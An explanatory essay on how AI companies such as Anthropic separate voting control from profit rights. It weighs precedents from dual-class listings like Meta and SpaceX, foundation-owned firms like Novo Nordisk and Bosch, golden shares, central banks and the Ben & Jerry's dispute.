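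Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about their lack of control. It said that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies and could make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also warned that the trust and the founders might have different interests from other shareholders, and that their decisions might reduce the value of class A stock. Investors still ordered about six times the shares on offer, Bloomberg reported on November 12, but the price fell below $83 within days of the listing.

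The sharpest critic of the structure was Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies. Before the listing, he called it "deviously self-serving" and said investors should get a "much larger discount". Afterwards, in Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, he called the governance "designed in hell for shareholders". He would consider buying the stock, but only well below his estimate of its value. The offer price was about 8% above that estimate.

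Damodaran first valued the whole company at $1.475 trillion, then reduced this to about $1.35 trillion because he expected higher computing costs and a greater regulatory burden. The reduction therefore does not measure what the missing votes are worth to him. His totals exceed the $968 billion figure partly because they include options as well as outstanding shares.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long opposed voting rights that exceed a founder's financial stake. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told The New York Times that the council would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked. He also said that the founders were ultimately "accountable to themselves".

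### Why strong demand does not put a price on votes

The demand for Anthropic's shares is weak evidence that investors do not mind giving up control, partly because orders in a popular offering overstate how much investors want to buy. A fund that wants $100 million of stock and expects to receive a sixth of what it orders has to order $600 million. If every fund did the same, the offering would look six times oversubscribed even though the funds wanted only as many shares as were for sale.

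Some buyers also had other reasons to order shares. According to a Financial Times analysis reported by Mint, existing investors received favourable allocations, and some could sell old shares on the first day if they agreed to keep the rest for longer. Insiders other than the founders held about 315 million shares that were eligible for sale that day, worth $26 billion at the offer price. An investor who wanted to sell early might have placed an order whatever she thought of the voting rights.

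The offering was also small for a company of this size. The Business Times put it at about 6% of the company, which the increase in the offering and the banks' option would raise to about 8%. A company that sells so little needs to attract only its most enthusiastic buyers. If investors with enough money to buy 8% of Anthropic did not care about votes, the company could sell at $83 even if everyone else would pay no more than $60 for a share without control. It would discover the wider discount only when it or its early investors tried to sell much more.

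Nenova's method of comparing share classes does not work for Anthropic. Classes F and T have no profit entitlement, every class A share has the same weak vote, and class N generally gains a vote as soon as an outsider buys it. Comparing the offer with the private round in May, before class F existed, does not help much either, because Anthropic's revenue and costs had changed a lot in six months.

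Votes may also be worth too little for a few days of trading to reveal their value. The American estimate of about 2% would come to $1.66 on an $83 share. On one Friday soon after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell by nearly 9%, more than four times as much. Investors had known the terms since October, and the market was worried about the cost of AI infrastructure at the time, so the fall is no evidence that they had come to regret the missing votes.

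Some buyers may hardly have thought about governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the offering, but few asked about the structure, according to DT Next. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital said of the stock, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Still, the offering shows that investors will pay about $120 billion for shares that give them almost no control, at least when they expect the company to grow very fast.

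### Who gained control?

The founders gained the most. Before the listing, they had no special voting share. They now have a majority of the general vote, which gives them almost all of the power over company-wide decisions that go to a stockholder vote. They also have much of the power to choose directors, since they can fill three board seats and have some influence over a fourth. They run the company day to day, so they already make most decisions about what to train and release.

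The trust is now better protected from investors, although it is more exposed to the founders. The directors it appointed also have more at stake in the share price than its trustees do. Narasimhan, one of them, has an interest in 176,050 class A shares, worth about $14.6 million at the offer price. If he voted for a delay that reduced the share price by 10%, he would lose nearly $1.5 million.

Investors lost influence. The board seat they elected under the 2023 arrangement is gone, and they cannot outvote the founders on any seat open to a general vote. People who bought in November knew this and could offer less. Those who invested before the autumn had bought into a company without class F. These earlier investors may have gained more from the listing than they lost in votes, but we cannot tell from a high share price whether they would have sold those votes for the same money.

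Whether the public gained depends on how the founders and trustees use their power. Anthropic points to its own record in the prospectus, saying that it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for safety reasons, and that it chose not to build image and video generators to put its computing power into research and safety instead. The founders' freedom to refuse some of the Pentagon's demands is another possible example. These decisions fit the mission, but a company focused on selling software to businesses might also have commercial reasons to skip video generation.

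No one outside Anthropic can vote the trustees or the founders out. The trustees elect their own successors, and the founders hold class F until they give it up or too few of them remain. But the listing made it easier for investors to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. Suing used to require a 2% stake, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May, and now requires only $2 million of stock. An investor could use such a suit to defend the mission, or to complain that the directors had given up too much profit for it.

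## What do nonvoting and dual-class shares show about stability?

Many companies sold the public shares that carried little power before Anthropic did. American companies have done so for more than a century, usually to keep a founder, a family or a bank in charge. Their history shows how long profit rights and control can stay separate, and what tends to reunite them.

### Dodge Brothers and the exchange's rule

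By 1900 nearly all American companies gave each share one vote, though state law allowed other arrangements. Bainbridge (1991), in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*, describes how a growing number began to sell two kinds of common stock, one with votes and one without. The carmaker Dodge Brothers became the notorious case. The investment bank Dillon, Read bought it in spring 1925, and Time reported that within a week the bank had recapitalised the company and begun selling its securities. The public paid $130 million for bonds, preferred shares and nonvoting common stock, while the bank controlled the company through voting stock it had bought for $2.25 million.

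William Ripley, a political economist at Harvard, called nonvoting stock the "crowning infamy" in a series of schemes to take votes away from public investors. In January 1926, after an outcry over Dodge's nonvoting stock, the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would give "careful thought" to voting control when companies applied to list. The exchange gradually turned this warning into a stricter policy and adopted a flat rule against nonvoting common stock in 1940.

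Ripley declared nonvoting stock dead in 1926, but at least 288 companies issued shares with few or no votes between 1927 and 1932, almost as many as in the eight years before. The split at Dodge lasted only until 1928, when Chrysler bought the company. Bainbridge thinks the Great Depression ended most of these arrangements, probably with help from Ripley and the exchange. One survey found just 30 companies with such shares on American markets between 1940 and 1978, and never more than 11 in a single year.

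The Ford Motor Company was the main exception. The exchange let it list in 1956 with a special class of shares for the Ford family. That class carries 40% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company issues, as long as the family keeps a minimum number of its shares. Nearly 70 years later, the family still had 40% of the votes with about 2% of the stock. Anthropic's class F share works the same way, with a fixed 50.1% of the votes.

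The exchange's rule gave way in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers made managers want votes that a raider could not buy. Bainbridge sets out the usual plan:

1. Shareholders approve a charter amendment that turns the existing stock into class A, with one vote a share.
2. The company gives every shareholder some class B shares, usually with ten votes each.
3. Holders who want to sell class B shares must first convert them into class A.
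4. Ordinary investors convert and sell over the years while the managers keep theirs, so the managers' share of the votes rises without their investing another dollar.

In 1984 General Motors announced a class of stock with half a vote per share, according to LexPlug's *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The New York Stock Exchange had to choose between its one-vote-per-share rule and one of its most important companies, and it stopped enforcing the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 1986) noted at a hearing that no other American market had such a rule. A company that disliked it could therefore list elsewhere.

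In 1988 the SEC tried to set a national standard with a rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' votes. A federal court struck down the rule in 1990 because the SEC had exceeded its authority. The exchanges then wrote a common policy, which the SEC approved in its *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994). Under that policy, a company may go public with unequal voting rights, and it may later add shares with fewer votes, but it generally may not create a new class with more votes after going public.

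The policy protects only existing public shareholders, so Anthropic would have found it much harder to create its founders' share after listing. That may help explain why it did so in the weeks before.

### Google and Snap

Google went public in 2004 with ten votes on each of its founders' shares. In 2012 it announced a nonvoting class C so it could keep issuing stock without reducing the founders' share of the votes, and shareholders sued. Google settled by promising to compensate class C holders if their shares traded more than 1% below the voting ones over the first year. It distributed the shares in April 2014 and later found that it owed $522 million, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. The plan went ahead despite the lawsuit, though Google had to pay for part of what the missing votes were worth.

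Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went further in March 2017 and sold nonvoting shares to the public. The listing was the first of its kind in America and raised $3.4 billion. Snap's two founders kept nearly 90% of the votes.

Pension funds and other large investors objected, and they won some restrictions from the companies that compile stock indexes. Index funds buy whatever their index contains, so a company left out loses a large group of automatic buyers. In July 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with several share classes from joining the S&P 500 and its sister indexes for smaller companies. Existing members, including Google's parent Alphabet, could stay. FTSE Russell, another index company, required that public investors hold at least 5% of a company's votes.

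S&P's ban, which it dropped in 2023, had not made unequal voting rights rare. Mukunda reports in *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance* that a record 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with less than 2% in 1980. The exchange's rule had failed because companies could list elsewhere. The index ban probably failed for a similar reason, since founders could still find plenty of buyers outside the S&P 500, and an index that leaves out too many successful companies stops being a good measure of the market.

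### How little stock a founder needs

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. He casts 10*x* votes and the others cast 1 − *x*. He has half the votes when these are equal, which happens when *x* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If a fraction *n* of all the shares has no vote, he needs even less:

*x* = (1 − *n*) / 11

The table applies this to three companies, using share counts from Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors*. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

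| Company | Ten-vote shares, as part of all shares | Nonvoting shares | Votes the ten-vote shares carry | Smallest stake with half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7% | 45% | 59% | 5.0% |
| Meta | 13% | None | 60% | 9.1% |
| SpaceX | 44% | None | 89% | 9.1% |

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, owns 13.4% of the company and casts 60.6% of the votes. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to give shareholders one nonvoting class C share per existing share. This would not initially change anyone's percentage of ownership or votes. But if Zuckerberg later sold all his class C shares, he would own 6.7% of Meta and still cast 60.6% of the votes. The smallest stake that could control Meta would fall from 9.1% to 4.5%. He could sell a fifth of his new shares immediately, and a separate agreement would restrict sales of the rest.

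Meta also wanted to sell class C shares to pay for AI, on which it expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A special committee of directors proposed that Zuckerberg's extra votes should end if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support any such clause, or a large share sale that reduced his voting control. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) points out that ordinary shareholders had no vote on the plan because he could approve it alone.

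Meta's outside shareholders had already made their views fairly clear. At the annual meeting in May, a proposal to give every share one vote won only 26% of the votes cast, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If all the votes from ten-vote shares were cast against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. Morningstar puts independent shareholders' support for such proposals at Alphabet and Meta at 79% to 92% in recent years, compared with about 30% for shareholder proposals on governance generally.

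These investors keep the shares they complain about, so they may mind less than their votes suggest. A fund loses nothing by supporting a proposal, but it could miss a large gain if it sold its Meta shares and the price then rose.

Going to court had more effect. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that investors including the California State Teachers' Retirement System and the Danish pension group PFA sued, claiming that Meta's directors had given in to pressure from Zuckerberg. In November Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial, which starts on April 19, 2027. This delays a $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta had abandoned a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

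### SpaceX's listing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had the largest listing in history in June 2026. Musk holds shares with extra votes that have no expiry date. Before the listing, he had about 42% of the equity and 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that the amended prospectus put his share of the votes after the listing at more than 82%.

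Large investors objected before the sale. Relying on press reports, the California public employees' pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials sent SpaceX a letter criticising about half a dozen of its planned rules. Fortune (2026) found all of them in the prospectus that was later published. Morningstar reports that the Danish fund AkademikerPension refused to invest, citing a "catastrophic governance structure" and an inflated price.

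SpaceX raised $75 billion anyway. Its shares rose 19% on the first day and were 67% above the offer price within three trading sessions, then fell more than 20% from that peak by June 23, according to the National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

Some of the demand came from index funds, which had to buy the shares. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026) reports that FTSE Russell and MSCI added SpaceX to major indexes within weeks. The Nasdaq 100 followed in July. Nasdaq triples the weight of companies with few publicly held shares, so a company that has sold 5% of its stock counts roughly as if it had sold 15%. S&P excluded SpaceX because it had not been profitable or listed for long enough, not because of its voting structure.

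A teacher whose pension fund tracks one of these indexes now owns part of SpaceX, though neither she nor the fund's manager decided that Musk's control was acceptable. As more money follows indexes, a successful share sale becomes weaker evidence of what investors think of the terms.

### What the studies measured

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) built a nearly complete list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. Relative to the value of their assets, these companies had higher market values when insiders had a larger share of the profits and lower market values when insiders had a larger share of the votes. Market values were also lower when the gap between the two shares, called the wedge, was larger.

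Weaker companies may be more likely to choose unequal voting rights, so Gompers and colleagues used features that predict dual-class status but should not affect later performance, such as whether the company bore a person's name when it went public. The estimates pointed in the same direction but were less precise.

Masulis, Wang and Xie studied American dual-class companies over roughly the same years to find the decisions behind the lower values. As the wedge widened, companies more often made acquisitions that lowered their share price, paid their chief executives more, and added less to the value of their shares through capital spending. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. These are the private benefits one would expect a controller with a small stake to take.

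The effect of dual-class shares on a company's value also depends on its age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies that had gone public since 1980 with similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies were worth more at first, but CNA's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* reports that they traded at a discount about seven to nine years after listing. The premium may fade because a founder's knowledge is most useful when the company is young, or because founders own less stock as time passes.

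CNA also cites a 2024 study in which companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most of the American stock market, did better on average over five and ten years if they had more than one share class. A low value and a high return can go together, because buyers who pay less in the expectation that a controller will waste money earn an unusually high return if he wastes less than they feared. The index also included Alphabet and Meta, whose large gains may have come more from advertising than from their voting rules.

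I would not put much weight on any one of these results. Together, they suggest that a wide and permanent gap between voting rights and profit rights costs investors money, but not enough to stop them from investing.

### Should extra votes expire?

The best-known criticism of permanent extra votes is a 2017 article by Lucian Bebchuk and the legal scholar Kobi Kastiel. They accept that a talented founder may deserve protection when a company lists, but think the reasons for it weaken as he ages and the business changes. Their examples include Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom with about 80% of the votes and a small part of the stock. At 92, he was in court over whether he could still make his own decisions.

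Bebchuk and Kastiel would let extra votes lapse after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the shareholders who don't benefit from them vote for an extension. The Council of Institutional Investors wants a limit of seven years. Controllers have little reason to agree to either. Suppose ending Zuckerberg's control would raise Meta's value of about $1.5 trillion by 5%, or $75 billion. His part of the gain would be about $10 billion, so he would refuse if control was worth more than that to him. If he had first sold half his stake, his part would be only about $5 billion. Founders therefore become less willing to give up control as they sell their shares, while outsiders stand to gain more from ending that control.

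Bebchuk and Kastiel expect this to happen at SpaceX. In *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, they argue that Musk will want to sell stock to spread his risk, and that other insiders' ten-vote shares will become one-vote shares when sold to outsiders, leaving him with a growing fraction of the ten-vote class. Their follow-up, *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (EIN Presswire), asks whether Musk, who is 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he dies, control will presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and the prospectus does not name them.

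Defenders of founder control argue that it makes long-term bets possible. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, says that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar power to fund decade-long bets that paid off. A founder who expected to lose control in year seven might avoid any project that would look bad until year nine. Legal scholars Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in 2019 that ending extra votes on a fixed date is arbitrary, and that they should end with an event such as the founder's departure. Anthropic's class F share works roughly this way, except that successors may be able to keep it going.

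Dorothy Lund (2019), another legal scholar, defended nonvoting shares on different grounds. Many investors, such as small shareholders and index funds, have little reason to study a company before they vote. If they vote anyway, they can outvote people who have studied it. Suppose uninformed investors own 60 of a company's 100 shares. If they swap those for slightly cheaper nonvoting shares, they lose votes they hardly used, and the informed owners of the other 40 shares decide.

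Lund's argument for nonvoting shares is a good one for the kind of company she describes, where well-informed outside investors hold the votes, but at Snap, Meta and SpaceX the votes went to founders. Her informed voters also own stock, so they lose money when they choose badly. Her argument explains why many investors in AI companies would give up little by not voting, but it gives no reason to think that trustees with no stock would vote better.

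Some companies merge their share classes. A few promise to do so in advance, as the discount website Groupon did, and its classes merged in 2016, five years after it listed. Others merge them by choice. Pajuste followed nearly 500 dual-class companies in seven European countries from 1996 to 2002. About a fifth merged their classes, but most kept unequal votes throughout, even while investors and politicians were pressing for reform. Owners were more willing to merge the classes when they would lose little control or when the company wanted to raise money. In Israel, Shmuel Hauser and Lauterbach studied 84 mergers of share classes and found that holders of the high-vote shares often received extra stock as compensation.

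### Founders and trustees

Part of this record applies to an AI company controlled by a public body. A split between profit and control lasts when only the people with the votes can end it. That was true of the Ford family for seven decades, and it would be just as true of a trust. Where courts have restrained controllers, as with Google and Meta, the controllers were trying to change the terms after investors had bought shares. A company that puts a trust in charge before it sells shares should therefore be less vulnerable to legal challenge than one that does so later.

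Investors' willingness to pay for these shares is harder to generalize to AI companies controlled by trustees, because nearly all the companies that sold them gave the votes to founders or families with a great deal of their own money at stake. Zuckerberg's 13.4% of Meta is worth about $200 billion, and Geo News puts his whole fortune at about $225 billion, so he would lose most of his wealth if the company failed. Investors who dislike his power can still trust that he wants the shares to rise, but they would not have that assurance with a trustee who owns no shares.

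The studies don't show how much this difference matters. Gompers and colleagues found that firm value rose with insiders' share of the profits, which suggests that value would be lower under a controller with no share. But their insiders usually held substantial stakes, and all of them could use control to enrich themselves. A trustee who is barred from hiring her relatives or selling the company a building she owns might waste less of the investors' money than a founder with 5% of the profits.

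A lasting split between profit and voting rights also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its purpose. Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta while changing its plans several times, and other shareholders could not have voted him out for it. A founder who promises to develop AI cautiously, or his heirs, could abandon that promise just as freely.

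## What do trusts, foundations and capped-return institutions show?

Companies and banks controlled by a foundation, a trust or a government with a stated purpose are closer precedents for a trustee-controlled AI company than Meta or SpaceX. Some of these arrangements have lasted a century, though mostly in easier conditions than an AI developer faces.

### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is publicly traded but controlled by a charitable foundation. Its class A shares carry ten times as many votes as class B shares of the same face value. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, owns all the A shares and some B shares, and reports holding 28.1% of the stock and 77.3% of the votes. Other investors therefore receive about 72% of each dividend but have less than 23% of the votes.

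The Foundation, which dates from 1924, is an enterprise foundation, a Danish legal form that has no owners and can control a business while giving money to charity. According to Novo Nordisk, the Foundation's articles forbid the sale of the A shares. The Foundation's *Ownership* adds that the Foundation must keep a majority of the votes and has chosen to hold at least 25.5% of the capital. At the end of 2012 it held 25.5% of the capital and 72.7% of the votes, according to a Foundation brochure, so the split has changed little since then.

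The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Novo Nordisk's dividends for 2025 came to 11.70 kroner a share, according to the company's announcement after its 2026 annual meeting. That is roughly 52 billion kroner ($8 billion) in total, of which the Foundation's part was nearly 15 billion. The Foundation gave away about 10 billion kroner in 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* confirms that its grants depend partly on its holding company's results.

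In 2025 the Foundation used its power against the company's board. Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen more than 40% that year as its American rival Eli Lilly took market share. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the Foundation thought the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market and too cautious about replacing management. The directors offered to add a few people with new skills, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change. The directors accepted the Foundation's demand on October 21, and Novo Nordisk (2025) cited the Foundation's voting majority as one reason. Seven of the twelve directors left, including the chair, Helge Lund.

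The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had previously run Novo Nordisk, took Lund's place. The Foundation's stated policy had been to support company chairs who were independent of it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that Sørensen would serve for only two or three years, but he also stayed on as chair of the Foundation. Fortune (2025) described the dispute as one over the pace of change. Minority investors prepared a protest vote, according to a Reuters report quoted in Alpha Spread's *Novo Nordisk Faces Shareholder Unrest Amid Board Changes*, but they could not have won even if all of them had voted against the change. Novo Nordisk (2025) confirmed Sørensen's election on November 14.

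This shows that a foundation can dismiss a board that displeases it, and that a policy of keeping its distance lasts only as long as the foundation wants it to. But the Foundation wanted the company to grow faster, and so did most of the other shareholders, even if they disliked the method. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a foundation ordered a profitable product off the market.

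Novo Nordisk's employees elect four of its twelve directors, as Danish law allows. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its employees a comparable right. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises enterprise foundations such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation and checks that they follow the law and their own articles, according to the foundation's *Board Competency Profile*.

### Bosch and Hershey

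The German engineering company Bosch separates profit from control more completely. Fried and Reiter report that a charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds about 94% of the equity but has no control rights. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the other 7%. The trust has almost no claim on the profits. Its partners, who include former Bosch managers, choose their own successors.

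This division dates from 1964, so people with hardly any financial stake have controlled one of Germany's largest companies for six decades. Bosch pays the charity a fairly small share of its profits and reinvests most of the rest, as Bebchuk and colleagues' model would predict, and the charity has no votes with which to demand more. But the charity exists to give money away and did not buy its stake in the hope of a market return.

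Bosch also doesn't need to please stock market investors. In 2025 it bought a heating and cooling business for about $8 billion without issuing shares to the public. Anthropic raised about 15 times as much from its listing and the related sales, and it may need to raise more.

The American chocolate maker Hershey has public investors, but a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children holds roughly 80% of the votes and has controlled the company since 1918. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell back to $65.

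The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trustees had wanted a sale that suited both the school and the investors, but the public official who supervised them stopped it on behalf of the town. Outside supervision can therefore make a purpose trust answer to more people, but they may be local voters rather than the people the trust was meant to help.

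### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has done much of the research on foundation-owned companies like Novo Nordisk. In a 2018 paper, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, he and three colleagues compared Danish companies of this kind with others. Those owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often say that about 60% of such companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of ordinary ones.

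The difference in financial performance is much smaller. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market did at least as well as other listed companies. Economists had reason to expect them to do worse, because nobody at a foundation personally gets richer when the company does well.

But founders usually give their companies to foundations late in life, after the companies have succeeded, so foundation-owned companies are not a random sample. Suppose 17 of every 100 new companies reach the age of 30, and 10 of those reach 40. A company that has lasted 30 years then has a 59% chance of reaching 40, whoever owns it. If founders handed over 30-year-old companies, foundation ownership could appear to raise the rate of survival to 40 from 10% to 59% without having any effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same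 age and size, but they cannot fully correct for a founder's judgement about which business is worth preserving.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. When a rival buys an ordinary company at a high price, the company may disappear from the records just as a bankrupt one does, although its shareholders have done well. A foundation that isn't allowed to sell its company will keep it independent even when a sale would be better for almost everyone.

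Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others, which is a more useful question for anyone designing such a company. They found that companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for example by having fewer people serve on both boards. Distance may help a foundation judge the company as an outside owner would. Here too, well-run foundations might be more likely to choose separate boards. Still, the finding counts somewhat against Novo Nordisk's decision to share a chair with its foundation, and against the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

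### Special shares at Reuters and Patagonia

A guardian can also protect a purpose without owning much of the company or choosing its directors. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, it created a single Founders Share and gave it to a separate company, whose trustees had to protect the Reuters Trust Principles, a 1941 commitment to independence and freedom from bias. Ordinary shareholders received the profits and elected the board, but nobody could own 15% or more of the company. If someone tried to take control or weaken the principles, the trustees could use the Founders Share to outvote everyone else.

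In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the merged business, more than three times the limit. The trustees waived the limit for Woodbridge, which promised to support the principles, and the merger closed in 2008.

It is hard to say whether the Founders Share passed this test. The limit was supposed to prevent anyone from controlling Reuters, and the trustees gave it up for the first buyer who made a serious offer. But they thought the merger would make Reuters stronger, and they used their veto to get a commitment from the new owner. They can still try to enforce that commitment because the Founders Share still exists, though they have much less bargaining power than before the merger now that one family can elect the board.

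Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Reuters trustees do not choose their successors alone. The committee that nominates new trustees has included judges from the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations, whose positions do not depend on the company.

In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave the company away using a purpose trust. His family transferred all the voting shares, about 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which gave it control of the company. The other 98%, which are nonvoting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on environmental causes. As Fried and Reiter point out, the family still guides both bodies and the company. No outside investor can complain about lost profits, and the arrangement is too new to have faced a change of generation.

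### Golden shares

Governments use a similar device to control particular decisions. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a golden share as a condition of approving the sale. The share gives the government no profits, but it lets the president block certain acts, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one director.

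The first test came within three months, when U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. The commerce secretary warned the company that the president would use his veto, and U.S. Steel backed down. The owner pays to keep the plant running while the president gets the credit, which makes him much like the controller without a stake that Bebchuk and colleagues model.

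A golden share could let a government block the release of a dangerous AI model without buying stock in the developer. But it would not let the government make the company do anything useful, such as spend more on safety research, and its value as a safeguard would depend on how careful the politicians who held it were. Britain and other European countries kept golden shares in many companies they privatised, but from 2002 onwards the European Court of Justice struck down several because they discouraged investment from other member states.

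### Central banks with private shareholders

Central banks are the best-known institutions that cap private shareholders' returns and give someone else control of policy. The United States has 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, which Congress created in 1913. Commercial banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System must buy stock in their regional bank, and they cannot sell it or use it as security for a loan. Smaller banks receive a dividend of 6% a year on the capital they have paid in. Larger banks receive either 6% or the yield on ten-year government bonds, whichever is lower. The Reserve Banks send the rest of their earnings to the Treasury after they cover their costs, pay these dividends and keep a limited reserve.

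Member banks elect six of the nine directors of their Reserve Bank, but this gives them little power over interest rates. A national committee of 12 sets the rates. Seven of its members are governors whom the U.S. president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five are Reserve Bank presidents, and since 2010 the three directors who represent the member banks have had no vote in choosing them.

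From late 2022 the Reserve Banks paid more interest than they earned and built up losses of more than $200 billion. They stopped sending money to the Treasury but kept paying dividends to their member banks. These private shareholders had a low cap on their return but a very secure claim to it, which makes their stock more like a loan than a stake in an AI company.

Congress has threatened the dividend more than losses have. Until 2016 every member bank received 6%. Congress then cut the rate for large banks to help pay for roads, and a bankers' association sued. It lost on appeal in 2019 because the original law had reserved Congress's right to change the terms. A government that caps investors' returns can later lower the cap, and investors in an AI company would take that risk into account.

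Private investors hold 45% of the Bank of Japan's capital, and the government holds the rest. The investors' certificates trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange but carry no votes, and the law limits dividends to 5% of the paid-in capital. Because that capital is 100 million yen, private holders together can receive at most 2.25 million yen a year, or about $15,000. They have had no control over Japanese monetary policy since the bank took this form in 1942.

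Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Bank of Japan has to persuade investors to give it money. National banks in the United States must join the Federal Reserve, and the Bank of Japan has very little private capital. Both can also create money, and no competitor can attract their investors by offering uncapped shares. An AI developer has none of these advantages. OpenAI removed its profit cap because it needed investors who could invest elsewhere.

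Electricity companies are a closer comparison. They raise large sums from private investors even though American regulators set their prices to allow a return of roughly 9% or 10% on equity. But their customers usually cannot switch to another supplier, so the return is fairly safe. If one AI developer became a regulated monopoly, a similar limit might work. It would be much harder to impose on several developers when each could lose everything to a competitor.

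### What went wrong at Ben & Jerry's

The most troubling precedent is Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter examined the agreements that let its independent directors overrule Unilever. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine and elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove one of their number.

These directors were responsible for the social mission, the integrity of the brand and the company's charitable giving. Unilever received all the profits, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For about 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors said that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and Unilever kept it open.

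The dispute over Israel arose because the two sets of powers overlapped. The directors wanted to stop sales in Israeli settlements, but Israeli law did not let the local licensee refuse customers because of where they lived. So in July 2021 the directors decided not to renew his licence. They considered this a matter of mission and brand. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel by other means. The directors publicly disowned that sentence.

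The directors sued after Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in 2022. In the settlement, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed over the recipients, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the chair's first choices. The directors sued again in 2024.

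Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, which forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

### Can guardians do too much?

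Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much because nobody can dismiss them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving something as vague as humanity's benefit. They warn of "double trouble", where guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and again at OpenAI in 2023, when directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman and most of them left instead.

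They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do the public much good, since competitors would take up the profitable projects the guardians rejected. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted such a structure when they left OpenAI to start their own companies, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

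Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail. Even if the three companies they found were a random sample, two failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 9% to 99%. They also lack a comparison group. The three arrangements have run for about 35 years in total, with two public breakdowns, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how often investor-elected boards cause disasters.

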